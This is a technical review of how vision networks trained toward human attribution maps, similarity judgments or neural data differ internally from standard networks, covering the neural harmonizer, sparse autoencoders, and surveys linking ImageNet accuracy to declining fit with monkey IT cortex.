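# How the internal representations of human-aligned deep networks differ from those of standard ones

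## Human-aligned networks, standard networks and how their insides are described

Human-aligned networks are deep neural networks whose training included measurements of how people or monkeys see. The measurements may be the parts of a picture that people find important for recognizing an object, people's judgments of which pictures look alike, or recordings from visual cortex. A standard network learns from its task alone, or from unlabelled images. (Category labels such as "shovel" do not count as measurements here, although people supplied them.)

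Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compare a standard network with a human-aligned one. Both are vision transformers, a common design explained below, and both name the object in a photograph. For each photograph, an attribution map marks the pixels that most affect the network's answer. In the standard network's maps, these pixels often lie on the background or on a watermark. In the human-aligned network's maps, they lie mostly on parts of the object, because its training added a penalty, called the neural harmonizer, for maps that differ from human ones. The human maps come from a game in which players mark the regions they consider important for recognition. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, report that players tended to choose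 the faces of animals and, for other objects, the part that makes them usable, such as the spade of a shovel.

A watermark can be a good clue to the label if photographs of one category tend to carry it, so accuracy alone would not reveal the difference. The difference matters especially to neuroscientists. For some years, networks that named objects more accurately also better predicted activity in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the high-level visual area that primates use to recognize objects. Linsley and colleagues find that this relation has since reversed among the most accurate networks. Comparing the insides of a harmonized network and a standard one might show what ordinary training does that brains do not.

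A deep network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations. The whole pattern of a layer's activations for one image is the layer's representation of that image. A convolutional network compares small sets of weights with the image content at every position, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In self-supervised training, the images themselves provide the training signal, for instance when the network has to fill in a hidden region. Adversarial training adds small pixel changes, computed to cause mistakes, to the training images and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. It uses no human measurements, yet an adversarially trained convolutional network had the most human-like attribution maps among the standard networks that Linsley and colleagues surveyed.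 "Human-aligned" therefore refers to how a network was made, and a standard network can also turn out to be human-like.

### What "aligned" refers to

For a network such as a harmonized vision transformer, which takes no instructions, the relevant sense of "aligned" is representational alignment. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define this as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. They treat the alignment of values as a separate topic, and they warn that closer representations do not always bring closer behaviour. Most writing on AI safety instead calls a system aligned when it does what people intend. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the word in this second sense, for language models fine-tuned on human preferences.

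Researchers have aimed at three alignment targets. The harmonizer addresses one of them, the set of image regions that a network uses. However, Fel and colleagues point out that two observers can pick the same regions and still combine them into a decision differently.

Networks can also be aligned with human similarity judgments. Experimenters show a person three images and ask which is the odd one out, or which of two looks more like the third. The kind of similarity the answers measure depends on the images. Coarse-grained judgments compare broad categories (is a buffalo more like a spider or more like grass?), while fine-grained ones compare near-identical images or members of one category, such as two species of butterfly. A network that ranks high on one kind of judgment can rank low on the other. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*,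 Colin, Oliver and Serre tested six vision transformers on both. DINOv3, a self-supervised network, agreed best with people on fine-grained judgments (87.8%) but scored 43.3% on coarse-grained ones. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had the lowest fine-grained score (83.5%) and the highest coarse-grained one (50.7%). The fine-grained scores all lie within about four points of each other, so their ranking deserves less weight than the coarse-grained gap.

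The last target is neural responses, for which the usual measure is neural predictivity. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's unit activations to each neuron's recorded responses to some images, then check how well the fitted sum predicts that neuron's responses to other images.

Measures of how closely a network resembles humans or monkeys are not interchangeable, because a network's score on one only weakly predicts its scores on others. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, collected scores for 80 networks on 69 such measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 networks, agreement with human importance maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure, though with so few networks and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the analysis could easily have missed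 a moderate correlation.

Alignment can be limited to particular layers of a network and to the kind of human judgment it was tuned on. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 paper on a method called AligNet, describes tuning networks toward human judgments of semantic similarity and then testing them on human judgments about small image patches. The scores barely changed. The paper gives two likely reasons. The patch judgments concern a different kind of similarity, and the test used the first five transformer layers, whereas the tuning acted directly only on much later ones.

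### Four levels at which two networks can differ

The most accessible level is behaviour, meaning the labels a network gives and the mistakes it makes. Attribution maps also belong at this level, even though people use them to explain networks. The maps that Fel and colleagues use are gradients of the output with respect to the input pixels. Any two networks that compute the same function from pixels to output have the same gradients, however different their inner workings. The watermark example is therefore evidence about behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the two networks.

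The geometry of a representation, meaning which images produce similar or dissimilar activations, is one level down. Two layers can have the same geometry even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

Networks can also be described at a lower level than their geometry, in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one describable property of the input, such as a wheel, a dog's ear or a stretch of grass. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out a computation. For example, a wheel feature and a windscreen feature in one layer might both feed, with positive weights, into a car feature in the next.

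The distinction between features and circuits matters for the harmonized network because two different changes could produce the same clean attribution map. Harmonization may have removed the watermark feature, or it may have left the feature as strong as before but caused later layers to stop giving it any weight. The first would mean that standard training learns the wrong features, and the second that it learns usable features but weights them badly. To tell these apart, researchers need to find the features in both networks and then intervene on them, for example by activation patching, which swaps an activation from one run into another.

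There is less evidence toward the bottom of this scale. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) distinguish the computations behind a model's decision from the individual elements those computations operate on, and study only the elements. In a position paper from the same year, *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, they criticize their field for spending nearly all its effort on building and comparing methods, and very little on using them to compare models.

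### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

It would be convenient if each neuron held one feature. Often it does not, and the standard explanation is superposition: a network encodes more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A layer with two neurons is enough to see how this could work. Suppose it has to store three features, an ear, a wheel and a watermark. Give each a direction in the plane of the two neurons, 120 degrees apart:

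$$e=(1,\,0),\qquad w=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad m=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

An image that contains only a wheel produces the activation $w$. A later layer can read off each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The wheel reading is 1 and the other two are −1/2. If the later layer sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, only the wheel reading remains.

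When an image contains both an ear and a wheel, the activation is $e+w=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The readings are 1/2 for the ear, 1/2 for the wheel and −1 for the watermark, so the two features present are read at half strength. When all three are present, their directions sum to zero and the layer holds no information. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

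The first neuron has a value of −1/2 for both a wheel and a watermark, so its value alone doesn't show which of the two was in the picture. Comparing networks neuron by neuron also does not work because rotating all three directions by 90 degrees makes both neurons respond quite differently, even though the features and the distances between images stay the same. Two training runs could easily differ in this way. Comparing distances between images can mislead too. If the wheel direction becomes three times as long, every image with a wheel moves away from the rest, although the three features are still the same.

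Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for recovering the directions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations $x$ of one layer. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The first step computes a score for every entry on the list and keeps only the $K$ largest. The second step multiplies the corresponding columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat x$ is close to $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature. In the example above, a list of three with $K=1$ could recover the ear, the wheel and the watermark if each image contained only one of them.

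Real feature lists are much longer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) use a list of 7,680 features to describe activations of 768 numbers, with at most 38 features active for any one image patch. They learn the features from every patch of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs.

How similar two networks appear can depend on which of the two levels is compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares pairs of networks by how much their ten nearest neighbours for an image overlap, first using ordinary activations and then SAE features. The overlap was typically higher for SAE features, especially between networks with different objectives or different kinds of input. Some of the apparent divergence in geometry may therefore come from differences in how strongly each network expresses features that both have.

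Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Because two SAEs can list different features for the same network, a mismatch between the feature lists of an aligned network and a standard one is weak evidence that the networks differ. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* avoids this problem by applying the original language model's SAE to the fine-tuned versions as well, but that SAE has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created.

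### Matched pairs and their confounds

Two networks picked from a public library usually differ in architecture, size, training images and objective, and any of these could explain a difference in their features. A matched pair rules out most of these explanations because its two networks share an architecture and most of their training, and differ mainly in the alignment step.

*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, compares a human-aligned and a standard network that are about as closely matched as any in the field. The standard network is DINOv2, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3, and the human-aligned one is a copy that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset of fine-grained human similarity judgments. The original agrees with 86.8% of those judgments and the copy with 95.5%. The harmonized and standard vision transformers are less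 closely matched, because Fel and colleagues applied the harmonizer during ImageNet training and took the standard networks' weights from their original developers. They confirmed that their training recipe without the harmonizer reproduced published accuracy for two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, but did not confirm this for the transformer.

Even the better pair differs in more than human likeness. The copy has seen extra images, since NIGHTS consists of judgments about synthetic image triplets, as *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* notes. The harmonized network saw no extra images, because the human maps cover photographs that were already in its training set. The copy has also trained for longer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that extended training of vision transformers lowers their agreement with human perception,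 as do larger models and stronger data augmentation. A short fine-tuning run differs from a longer ImageNet run, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that the additional steps have no effect.

DINOv2 has an ImageNet accuracy of 84% and its aligned copy has 77%, so a feature that seems to have disappeared through alignment may have done so because the network became worse at telling categories apart. Harmonization, by contrast, raised the vision transformer's accuracy by 4%. If the same internal change appeared in both pairs of networks, a shift in accuracy would be a poor explanation for it.

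The most serious gap is the lack of a control to test whether the human content of the judgments is responsible for the results. A suitable control would be a third copy of DINOv2, fine-tuned on the same triplets for the same number of steps, but with labels that did not come from people. Shuffled labels would hold the images and training steps fixed, but the network would have only noise to learn. Labels computed from pixel differences, or from another network's similarities, would be a harder test because they have a structure of their own. Colin, Oliver and Serre compare the aligned copy with DINOv2 and DINOv3, neither of which can serve as this control.

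Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, give good reason to think such a control could change the interpretation. They trained networks from scratch with the same architecture, images and recipe, and varied only the labels. They made the labels by splitting the ImageNet images at the median along the main axes of variation in an existing network's representation, which gave between 2 and 64 broad classes. Networks that learned as few as eight of these classes matched or exceeded a 1,000-class network in their similarity to high-level visual cortex, and came closer to human similarity judgments. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels did much worse and were less brain-like than an untrained network.

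That training used no human similarity judgments. Humans may still have influenced it indirectly, since the source networks included CLIP, which learned from captions, and AlexNet, which learned from human category labels. The judgments in question were also coarse-grained, unlike those in NIGHTS. Still, changing the labels was enough to make networks more human-like, so comparing a pair of networks without the control cannot show how much of their difference comes from human perception and how much from training on a differently structured target.

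## Surveys of many networks against human and monkey data

The suspicion that ordinary training leads networks away from human vision came from surveys of many networks, not from matched pairs. In these surveys, researchers collect dozens or hundreds of trained networks, score each one for its resemblance to people or monkeys, and plot the scores against accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Such a plot can show that resemblance fell as accuracy rose without showing what caused the fall.

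### Importance maps from people and from networks

Most of the human maps come from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player saw a photograph with its category written above it and painted over the parts that seemed most informative. A network then classified the object from only the painted parts. The round ended when the network classified it correctly or after seven seconds, and quicker rounds earned more points. During 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. A pixel's importance is the share of players who painted it.

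Players seem to have marked what matters to people rather than learned what helps the network. The 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.61% against 53.64%). Ten of the photographs had also appeared in Clicktionary, an earlier game with a human partner, and the maps from the two games correlated at 0.59. Two ClickMe players agreed with each other about as well (0.58). In a separate experiment, people saw pictures for 400 milliseconds and sorted animals from other objects. Their accuracy reached its maximum once 40% of the ClickMe regions were visible, which was 6% of the pixels. So the maps mark regions that are enough for recognition. Because the players chose these regions deliberately, they may differ from the ones people rely on when they see the whole picture.

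Fel and colleagues compared the human maps with the gradient maps of 84 networks. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by importance in both maps and correlated the two rankings. Human maps are noisy, so even a perfect model of human vision would not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate a realistic maximum, they split the players into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the maps of the two halves, which gave 0.66 on average. They then divided each network's correlation by this average to get its score. The convolutional network DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

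ConvNext, the most accurate network in the survey at 85.8%, scored only 22% for resemblance to the human maps, the same as BagNet33, which labels just 63% of the images correctly. Resemblance rose with accuracy up to DenseNet121. Beyond that, the best score at each level of accuracy fell, though not every accurate network scored below every less accurate one.

A control experiment makes all these scores less impressive. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, and so do the regions that players painted. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single central blob and scored it as if it were a network's map. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the blob, which is the same for every photograph. Some of the differences between low-scoring networks could simply reflect how strongly their gradients concentrate in the centre.

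Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps, which cover 200 photographs. They also tested how people and networks use the important regions. They had 199 people sort the Clicktionary photographs into animals and non-animals. Each photograph appeared in grey against scrambled noise, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible, and participants had little more than half a second to answer. The researchers plotted accuracy against the percentage of important pixels visible, both for people and for each network. They counted a network's answer as "animal" whenever the likeliest of its 1,000 categories was an animal. BagNet33, one of the least accurate networks, came closest to the human curve.

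The trade-off appears in all three datasets, but networks that score as human-like on one do not always do so on the others. Across the standard networks, scores on ClickMe and Clicktionary correlated at 0.77, and scores on ClickMe and the speeded task at 0.51. Scores on Clicktionary and the speeded task correlated at only 0.21, which was not significant, even though the Clicktionary maps determined which pixels participants saw in the speeded task. It is therefore risky to treat the three results as replications of the same finding.

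### Recordings from inferotemporal cortex

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, mapped how strongly neurons in monkey IT cortex respond to each part of a large photograph. In a typical study of IT cortex, the monkey looks at the centre of a picture and each neuron gives one response per picture. Here, the monkeys held their gaze still while the researchers moved the photograph, so that one part after another fell within the small area of the visual field that drives the neurons. One monkey saw each photograph at 289 positions (a 17 × 17 grid) and the other at 81 (9 × 9).

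Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks against these recordings. They used 14 photographs per monkey, cut each network's activations into patches that matched the recorded positions, and measured neural predictivity. In all three recorded areas, the best predictivity that networks achieved declined as ImageNet accuracy rose. One of their own examples shows no decline, however, as a small ConvNext with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. Self-supervised and adversarially trained networks had the same limit on predictivity as the others.

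The spatial maps are also a clue to what goes wrong. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds. The neurons use context too, but it is context that predicts a face. Arcaro and colleagues found that these neurons respond to a hat or a box when it sits above a body, where a face would normally be.

The dataset is small, with only 14 photographs per monkey and three electrode arrays of about 32 sites each. Arcaro and colleagues found the sites within an array so uniform that they pooled them for their analyses, so the 95 recording sites provide far fewer than 95 independent tests. All three arrays were in patches of cortex that prefer faces. In the two middle patches, responses to faces were roughly four times as strong as responses to other images, whereas ImageNet has no face category. Because the monkeys did not see the same part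 of a photograph repeatedly, Linsley and colleagues used an unusual noise ceiling. They took each neuron's highest correlation with another neuron as the most that any network could achieve.

To address the worry about faces, they showed the same trade-off for 104 networks on three other IT datasets, in which the neurons were selective for objects. These datasets come from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they match primate data. They have a different weakness, since their images are greyscale versions of rendered objects and natural images. A simple classifier distinguished the images in the main Brain-Score dataset from ImageNet photographs with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 56.5%, close to chance, for the images in the spatially mapped recordings. An unfamiliar image style could explain poor predictions on Brain-Score, and a preference for faces could explain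 them in the mapped recordings, but neither would easily explain both.

### The reversal near 70% accuracy

In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues found that networks on Brain-Score became better at predicting IT responses until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, the best scores declined. Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so the training history of an entry is often unknown. The team therefore repeated the analysis on several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library of standardized implementations, and found the same reversal. All of these networks had at least their final training on ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

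TIMM includes records of how its networks were built, so the team could look for causes of the differences in neural predictivity. They split the networks at the turning point into a less accurate and a more accurate group, then used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the differences each design factor explained. The factors included architecture type, the numbers of layers and parameters, input size, and whether training had included internet-scale images or captions. ImageNet accuracy and training set size both mattered in the less accurate group, but no design choice explained which networks in the more accurate group predicted the neurons better.

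Linsley and colleagues conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. Their results support a weaker claim, that a single obvious property, such as being a transformer or having many parameters, is unlikely to account for the decline. The analysis could miss a factor that matters if the networks in a group hardly differ in it, or if it was not on the list of factors examined. Data augmentation and the length of training, which both matter according to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, were not on the list.

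### Evidence that scale helps or does no harm

Other measures of human-likeness have gone up. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate networks make object decisions closer to those of people, and they cite work by Geirhos and colleagues in which even the patterns of errors grew more human-like. A pattern of errors needs a measure that discounts accuracy, because two observers who are nearly always right will agree nearly always. The usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

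$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 90% of images. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, and they fail on the same images far more often than they would by chance.

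A network's errors can also be more human-like without higher accuracy. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a network whose early stage resembles V2, the second area of visual cortex. Its ImageNet accuracy is substantially lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture, but it matches people's choices and errors on distorted images better than all of them do.

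The most careful evidence on scale comes from Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, whose latest version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. (The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas that leads from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT cortex.) Rather than collect finished networks, they trained more than 600 from scratch. They varied the architecture, the width and depth of the networks, and the number of training images per category, which ranged from one to the full dataset. They then scored the networks on Brain-Score recordings from the four areas, and on how closely their confusions between objects matched those of primates. With $C$ for training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the curves they fitted are:

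$$S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06},\qquad S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

A score of 1 is the highest that noise in the data allows. On these curves, going from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations raises the behavioural score from about 0.30 to 0.47, but the neural score only from 0.39 to 0.44. The neural curve levels off at 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches 1, but so slowly that a score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations, a hundred trillion times as many as $10^{18}$. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

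Adding data raised scores more than adding parameters did, and the best use of extra compute was to put most of it toward data. Architectures scored very differently after little training but ended up with similar scores. Self-supervised training of ResNets led to the same kind of plateau. Extra compute raised scores for IT cortex, where the surveys report a decline, more than it did for V1, V2 or V4.

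This plateau seems to contradict the decline found in the surveys. The fitted curve can only rise towards a limit, so it could not have shown a decline, but Gokce and Schrimpf's plot of neural scores against accuracy does not depend on the curve and also levels off. A more important difference is the range of networks. Their main training sets were ImageNet and EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million images, whereas the TIMM survey includes networks pretrained on internet-scale data. Perhaps enlarging a network under a fixed recipe leads to a plateau, and the new recipes of recent years added the decline. Descriptions of the trend on Brain-Score also differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) summarizes earlier work on it as a rise that flattens at higher accuracy, and does not mention a fall.

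In human brain data, larger models tended to predict responses slightly better. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), prediction scores rose from 0.096 for the smallest version of DINOv3 to 0.107 for the largest, and the differences were statistically reliable. With the same architecture and number of training images, models trained on photographs of things people normally see predicted responses in some brain areas better than models trained on satellite images or pictures of cells.

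On current evidence, scaling networks up makes their confusions more human-like but does little to improve how well they predict neural responses. The claim that networks have become worse, rather than just stopped improving, depends on the surveys of finished networks.

### Rival explanations for the decline

Fel and colleagues regard shortcuts as a likely cause. A shortcut is a clue, such as a watermark, that works on a benchmark for accidental reasons. The attribution maps and the background responses in the monkey study fit this explanation. But shortcuts specific to ImageNet should stop working on pictures collected in another way, and Linsley and colleagues report similar reversals when they measure accuracy on harder benchmarks. These include ObjectNet, which its makers designed to control for such biases. Networks that do well on these benchmarks must have learned something that transfers.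 Shortcuts may still contribute, particularly those that hold across most internet photographs, such as the link between cows and grass.

Errors in the ImageNet labels could also produce a spurious trade-off. Many photographs contain several objects but carry a single label, so part of the accuracy above some level might come from guessing which object the labellers had in mind, and a good match to human vision would not help with that. Linsley and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in the TIMM survey with a corrected version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image, and the reversal remained. However, the networks had still learned from the original labels, so label noise could have shaped their features.

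Networks can diverge from the human and monkey data without exceeding human accuracy. In the TIMM survey, 111 networks (30%) fell within the range of human accuracy and only four exceeded it, too few to produce the whole decline. The Brain-Score reversal begins at about 70% accuracy, far below that of today's best networks. These results count against the explanation that accurate networks have found useful features that people cannot see, but they don't exclude it, because a network could use such features and still make enough other mistakes to stay below human accuracy.

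The benchmarks may be misleading, because a network's score depends heavily on how researchers compute its importance maps. The gradient maps of a standard vision transformer reached 28.7% of the human ceiling, a correlation of about 0.19. When Fel and colleagues made maps by tracing how its attention layers pass information between image patches, the correlation with ClickMe was 0.393. In 2018, Linsley and colleagues used the strength of activations in a late layer and a slightly different ceiling, and two standard networks scored 44% and 64%, both above the best gradient score in the later survey. The low absolute scores are therefore partly due to the use of gradients. It is less clear that gradients explain the trade-off, because it persisted when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which removes fine-grained noise.

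*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, with linear prediction, the best vision models now predict human visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain does. Such a benchmark cannot rank good models, so a plateau in its scores is meaningless. Scores on the monkey data level off at about half of what the noise allows, so the same problem would arise there only if one monkey's neurons also predicted another's poorly.

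Declines at the high-accuracy edge of a plot may also be a statistical artifact. The surveys often trace the best score at each level of accuracy, and the best of a few scores is usually lower than the best of many. So if a survey contains few networks at the highest accuracies, their best score will tend to be lower even when accuracy has no effect on resemblance. An average trend across all the networks would not have this problem.

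### Why correlations across networks do not identify a mechanism

Suppose that enlarging a network makes it slightly more human-like, heavy data augmentation makes it much less so, and both raise accuracy. If engineers usually train larger networks with heavier augmentation, the larger networks in a survey will look less human-like, even though enlarging any one network would have made it more so. Statistical adjustment can separate the two effects only if some large networks had light augmentation and some small ones had heavy augmentation, and only if someone recorded how much each network had. But engineers tend to change size, data and training method together from one generation of networks to the next.

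The evidence is also weaker than the number of networks suggests. Linsley and colleagues tested 24 versions of ResNet on the mapped recordings. Networks from one family share most of their design and often their training code, so a peculiarity of one design or training method can appear many times in the plot and be mistaken for a general law.

Even if accuracy itself did cause the decline, the surveys would not show how. Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled training shows how more compute affects a score, but different internal changes could produce the same score or the same attribution map. Harmonized networks are more human-like than standard networks of similar accuracy, which rules out one form of the trade-off, that high accuracy requires an unhuman strategy. The experiments that produced these networks deliberately changed the training objective, so they are much better evidence than any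 survey of what drives the divergence.

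## Training networks on the image regions people use

The neural harmonizer penalizes a network during training when its attribution maps differ from human ones. Fel and colleagues designed it to work with any architecture without lowering accuracy. They chose not to build brain-like parts into networks because, in their view, this tends to lower accuracy and needs a new design for every architecture.

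### The harmonizer's loss

For a photograph $x$, a network with weights $\theta$ produces an output $f_\theta(x)$. Its attribution map is the gradient $g(f_\theta,x)=\nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output. The human map, $\phi$, comes from ClickMe. The two maps have different units, and the human map is too imprecise to compare pixel by pixel, so the harmonizer processes both before comparing them.

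It first builds a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of $N$ versions of the map in which each level $\mathcal P_i$ is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. At each level, the function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The positive part, written $^+$, then sets every below-average value to zero. The loss sums the distances between the two processed maps over all levels and adds two ordinary training terms:

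$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\big(z(\mathcal P_i(g(f_\theta,x)))\big)^+-\big(z(\mathcal P_i(\phi))\big)^+\Big\|_2+\mathcal L_{\text{CCE}}(f_\theta,x,y)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

To see why the pyramid matters, suppose the human map is a strip of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0). Network A's map is (0, 1, 0, 0), with its peak one pixel to the right, and network B's is (0, 0, 0, 1), with its peak at the far end. At full resolution, both are a distance of 2.45 from the human map. For the next level, we can average neighbouring pairs of pixels as a simple substitute for the Gaussian blur. The human map and A's map both become (½, 0), while B's becomes (0, ½), so A's distance falls to 0 and B's to 1.41. Without the coarser level, training would penalise both networks equally, even though A's peak is closer to the human one.

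Standardization makes the penalty independent of the size of the gradients. Shrinking all of a network's gradients to a thousandth of their size would leave its penalty unchanged, so the network can lower the penalty only by moving its gradients to other places in the image. Taking the positive part restricts the comparison to regions that matter to people, the network, or both, so the network does not have to copy the noise in regions that few players touched.

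The second term, $\mathcal L_{\text{CCE}}$, is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$. Without it, a network could produce perfect maps without learning to classify images. The last term penalizes large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ sets how much the maps count relative to the labels.

Fewer than 200,000 of the roughly 1.28 million training photographs have human maps. For the rest, the network learns from the label alone. The loss does not refer to units or layers, so any internal change that produces the right gradients satisfies it equally well.

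### Agreement with human maps

The vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0, a compact convolutional network, gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. The harmonized transformer must have learned more than that objects tend to be in the middle of an image, because the central blob scored below 38%, the best result of any standard network in the survey. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the standard transformer came with its developers' weights and training recipe.

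Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, list 14 harmonized networks, including several versions of two architectures with different weights on the map term:

| Architecture | Weight on the maps | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 20 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B16 | 5 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
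| ConvNext Tiny (six versions) | 1 to 10 | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny (lowest weight) | 1 | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny (highest weight) | 10 | 78.1% | 59.0% |

In MaxViT, increasing the weight of the map term tenfold raised agreement by almost 14 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. This graded response is good evidence that the map term itself produces the effect. ConvNext shows no trend over the same range, perhaps because its agreement had already reached its maximum at the lowest weight.

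Fel and colleagues saw the greatest benefit in the transformer and suspected that the harmonizer suits architectures with few built-in assumptions about images. The longer list does not support this, because the convolutional ConvNext reached the same level as the transformer, while MaxViT, which contains attention layers, stayed well below it.

All 14 networks have accuracies below 79%, whereas the surveys found the worst agreement among networks well above 80%. The results therefore show that harmonization can give a moderately accurate network much more human-like maps than standard networks have, but not that it can do the same for a network with 90% accuracy. Linsley and colleagues did not try to harmonize such networks, which usually get their accuracy from pretraining on larger image collections that have no ClickMe maps.

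### Recognizing objects from a few visible parts

The speeded task with partly visible objects measures behavior that the training loss did not target. Fel and colleagues scaled the accuracy of people and networks by their accuracy on intact pictures, then compared how quickly it rose as more of the object became visible. The standard vision transformer needed to see more of the object than people did to reach the same scaled accuracy. The harmonized version followed the human curve closely and departed from the trade-off between accuracy and human-like decisions found in standard networks.

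This is a real change in behaviour, since the score depends on the labels the network gives and not on its gradients. One might expect the change, because the pictures revealed the pixels that people had marked as most important, and a network trained to use such pixels has an advantage when it can see nothing else. A stricter test would reveal object parts in random order, or in the order of a standard network's own map. The pictures also covered only five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle.

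The correlation between networks' similarity to people on Clicktionary and on the speeded task rose from 0.21 to 0.53 once the harmonized networks were included. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmonizer aligned both which image regions networks use and how they use them. But a handful of networks that score high on both measures will raise the correlation even if the measures remain unrelated among the others.

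### Predicting neurons in IT cortex

A more demanding test uses another species and no gradients at all. Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks and measured how well their units predicted the spatially mapped IT recordings from two monkeys. The harmonized networks did better than the best of 135 standard networks in all three recorded areas. In the first monkey, the statistics were T(5) = 5.30 for the middle face patch and T(5) = 6.11 for the posterior one. In the second monkey's middle patch, the result was T(5) = 6.89. (The main text names the transformer LeViT among the six, while the appendix has ViT-B16 in its place.)

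The comparison is strict in two ways. The best of 135 scores is partly due to luck, which makes it harder to beat, and the team chose the loss weights for accuracy on ImageNet rather than for neural predictivity. The statistical test is less strict. Its five degrees of freedom are consistent with treating the six harmonized networks as the sample and the best standard score as a fixed number. Such a test shows that harmonized networks as a group do better on these recordings. But each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the test can't show that the networks would do better with other photographs or other monkeys.

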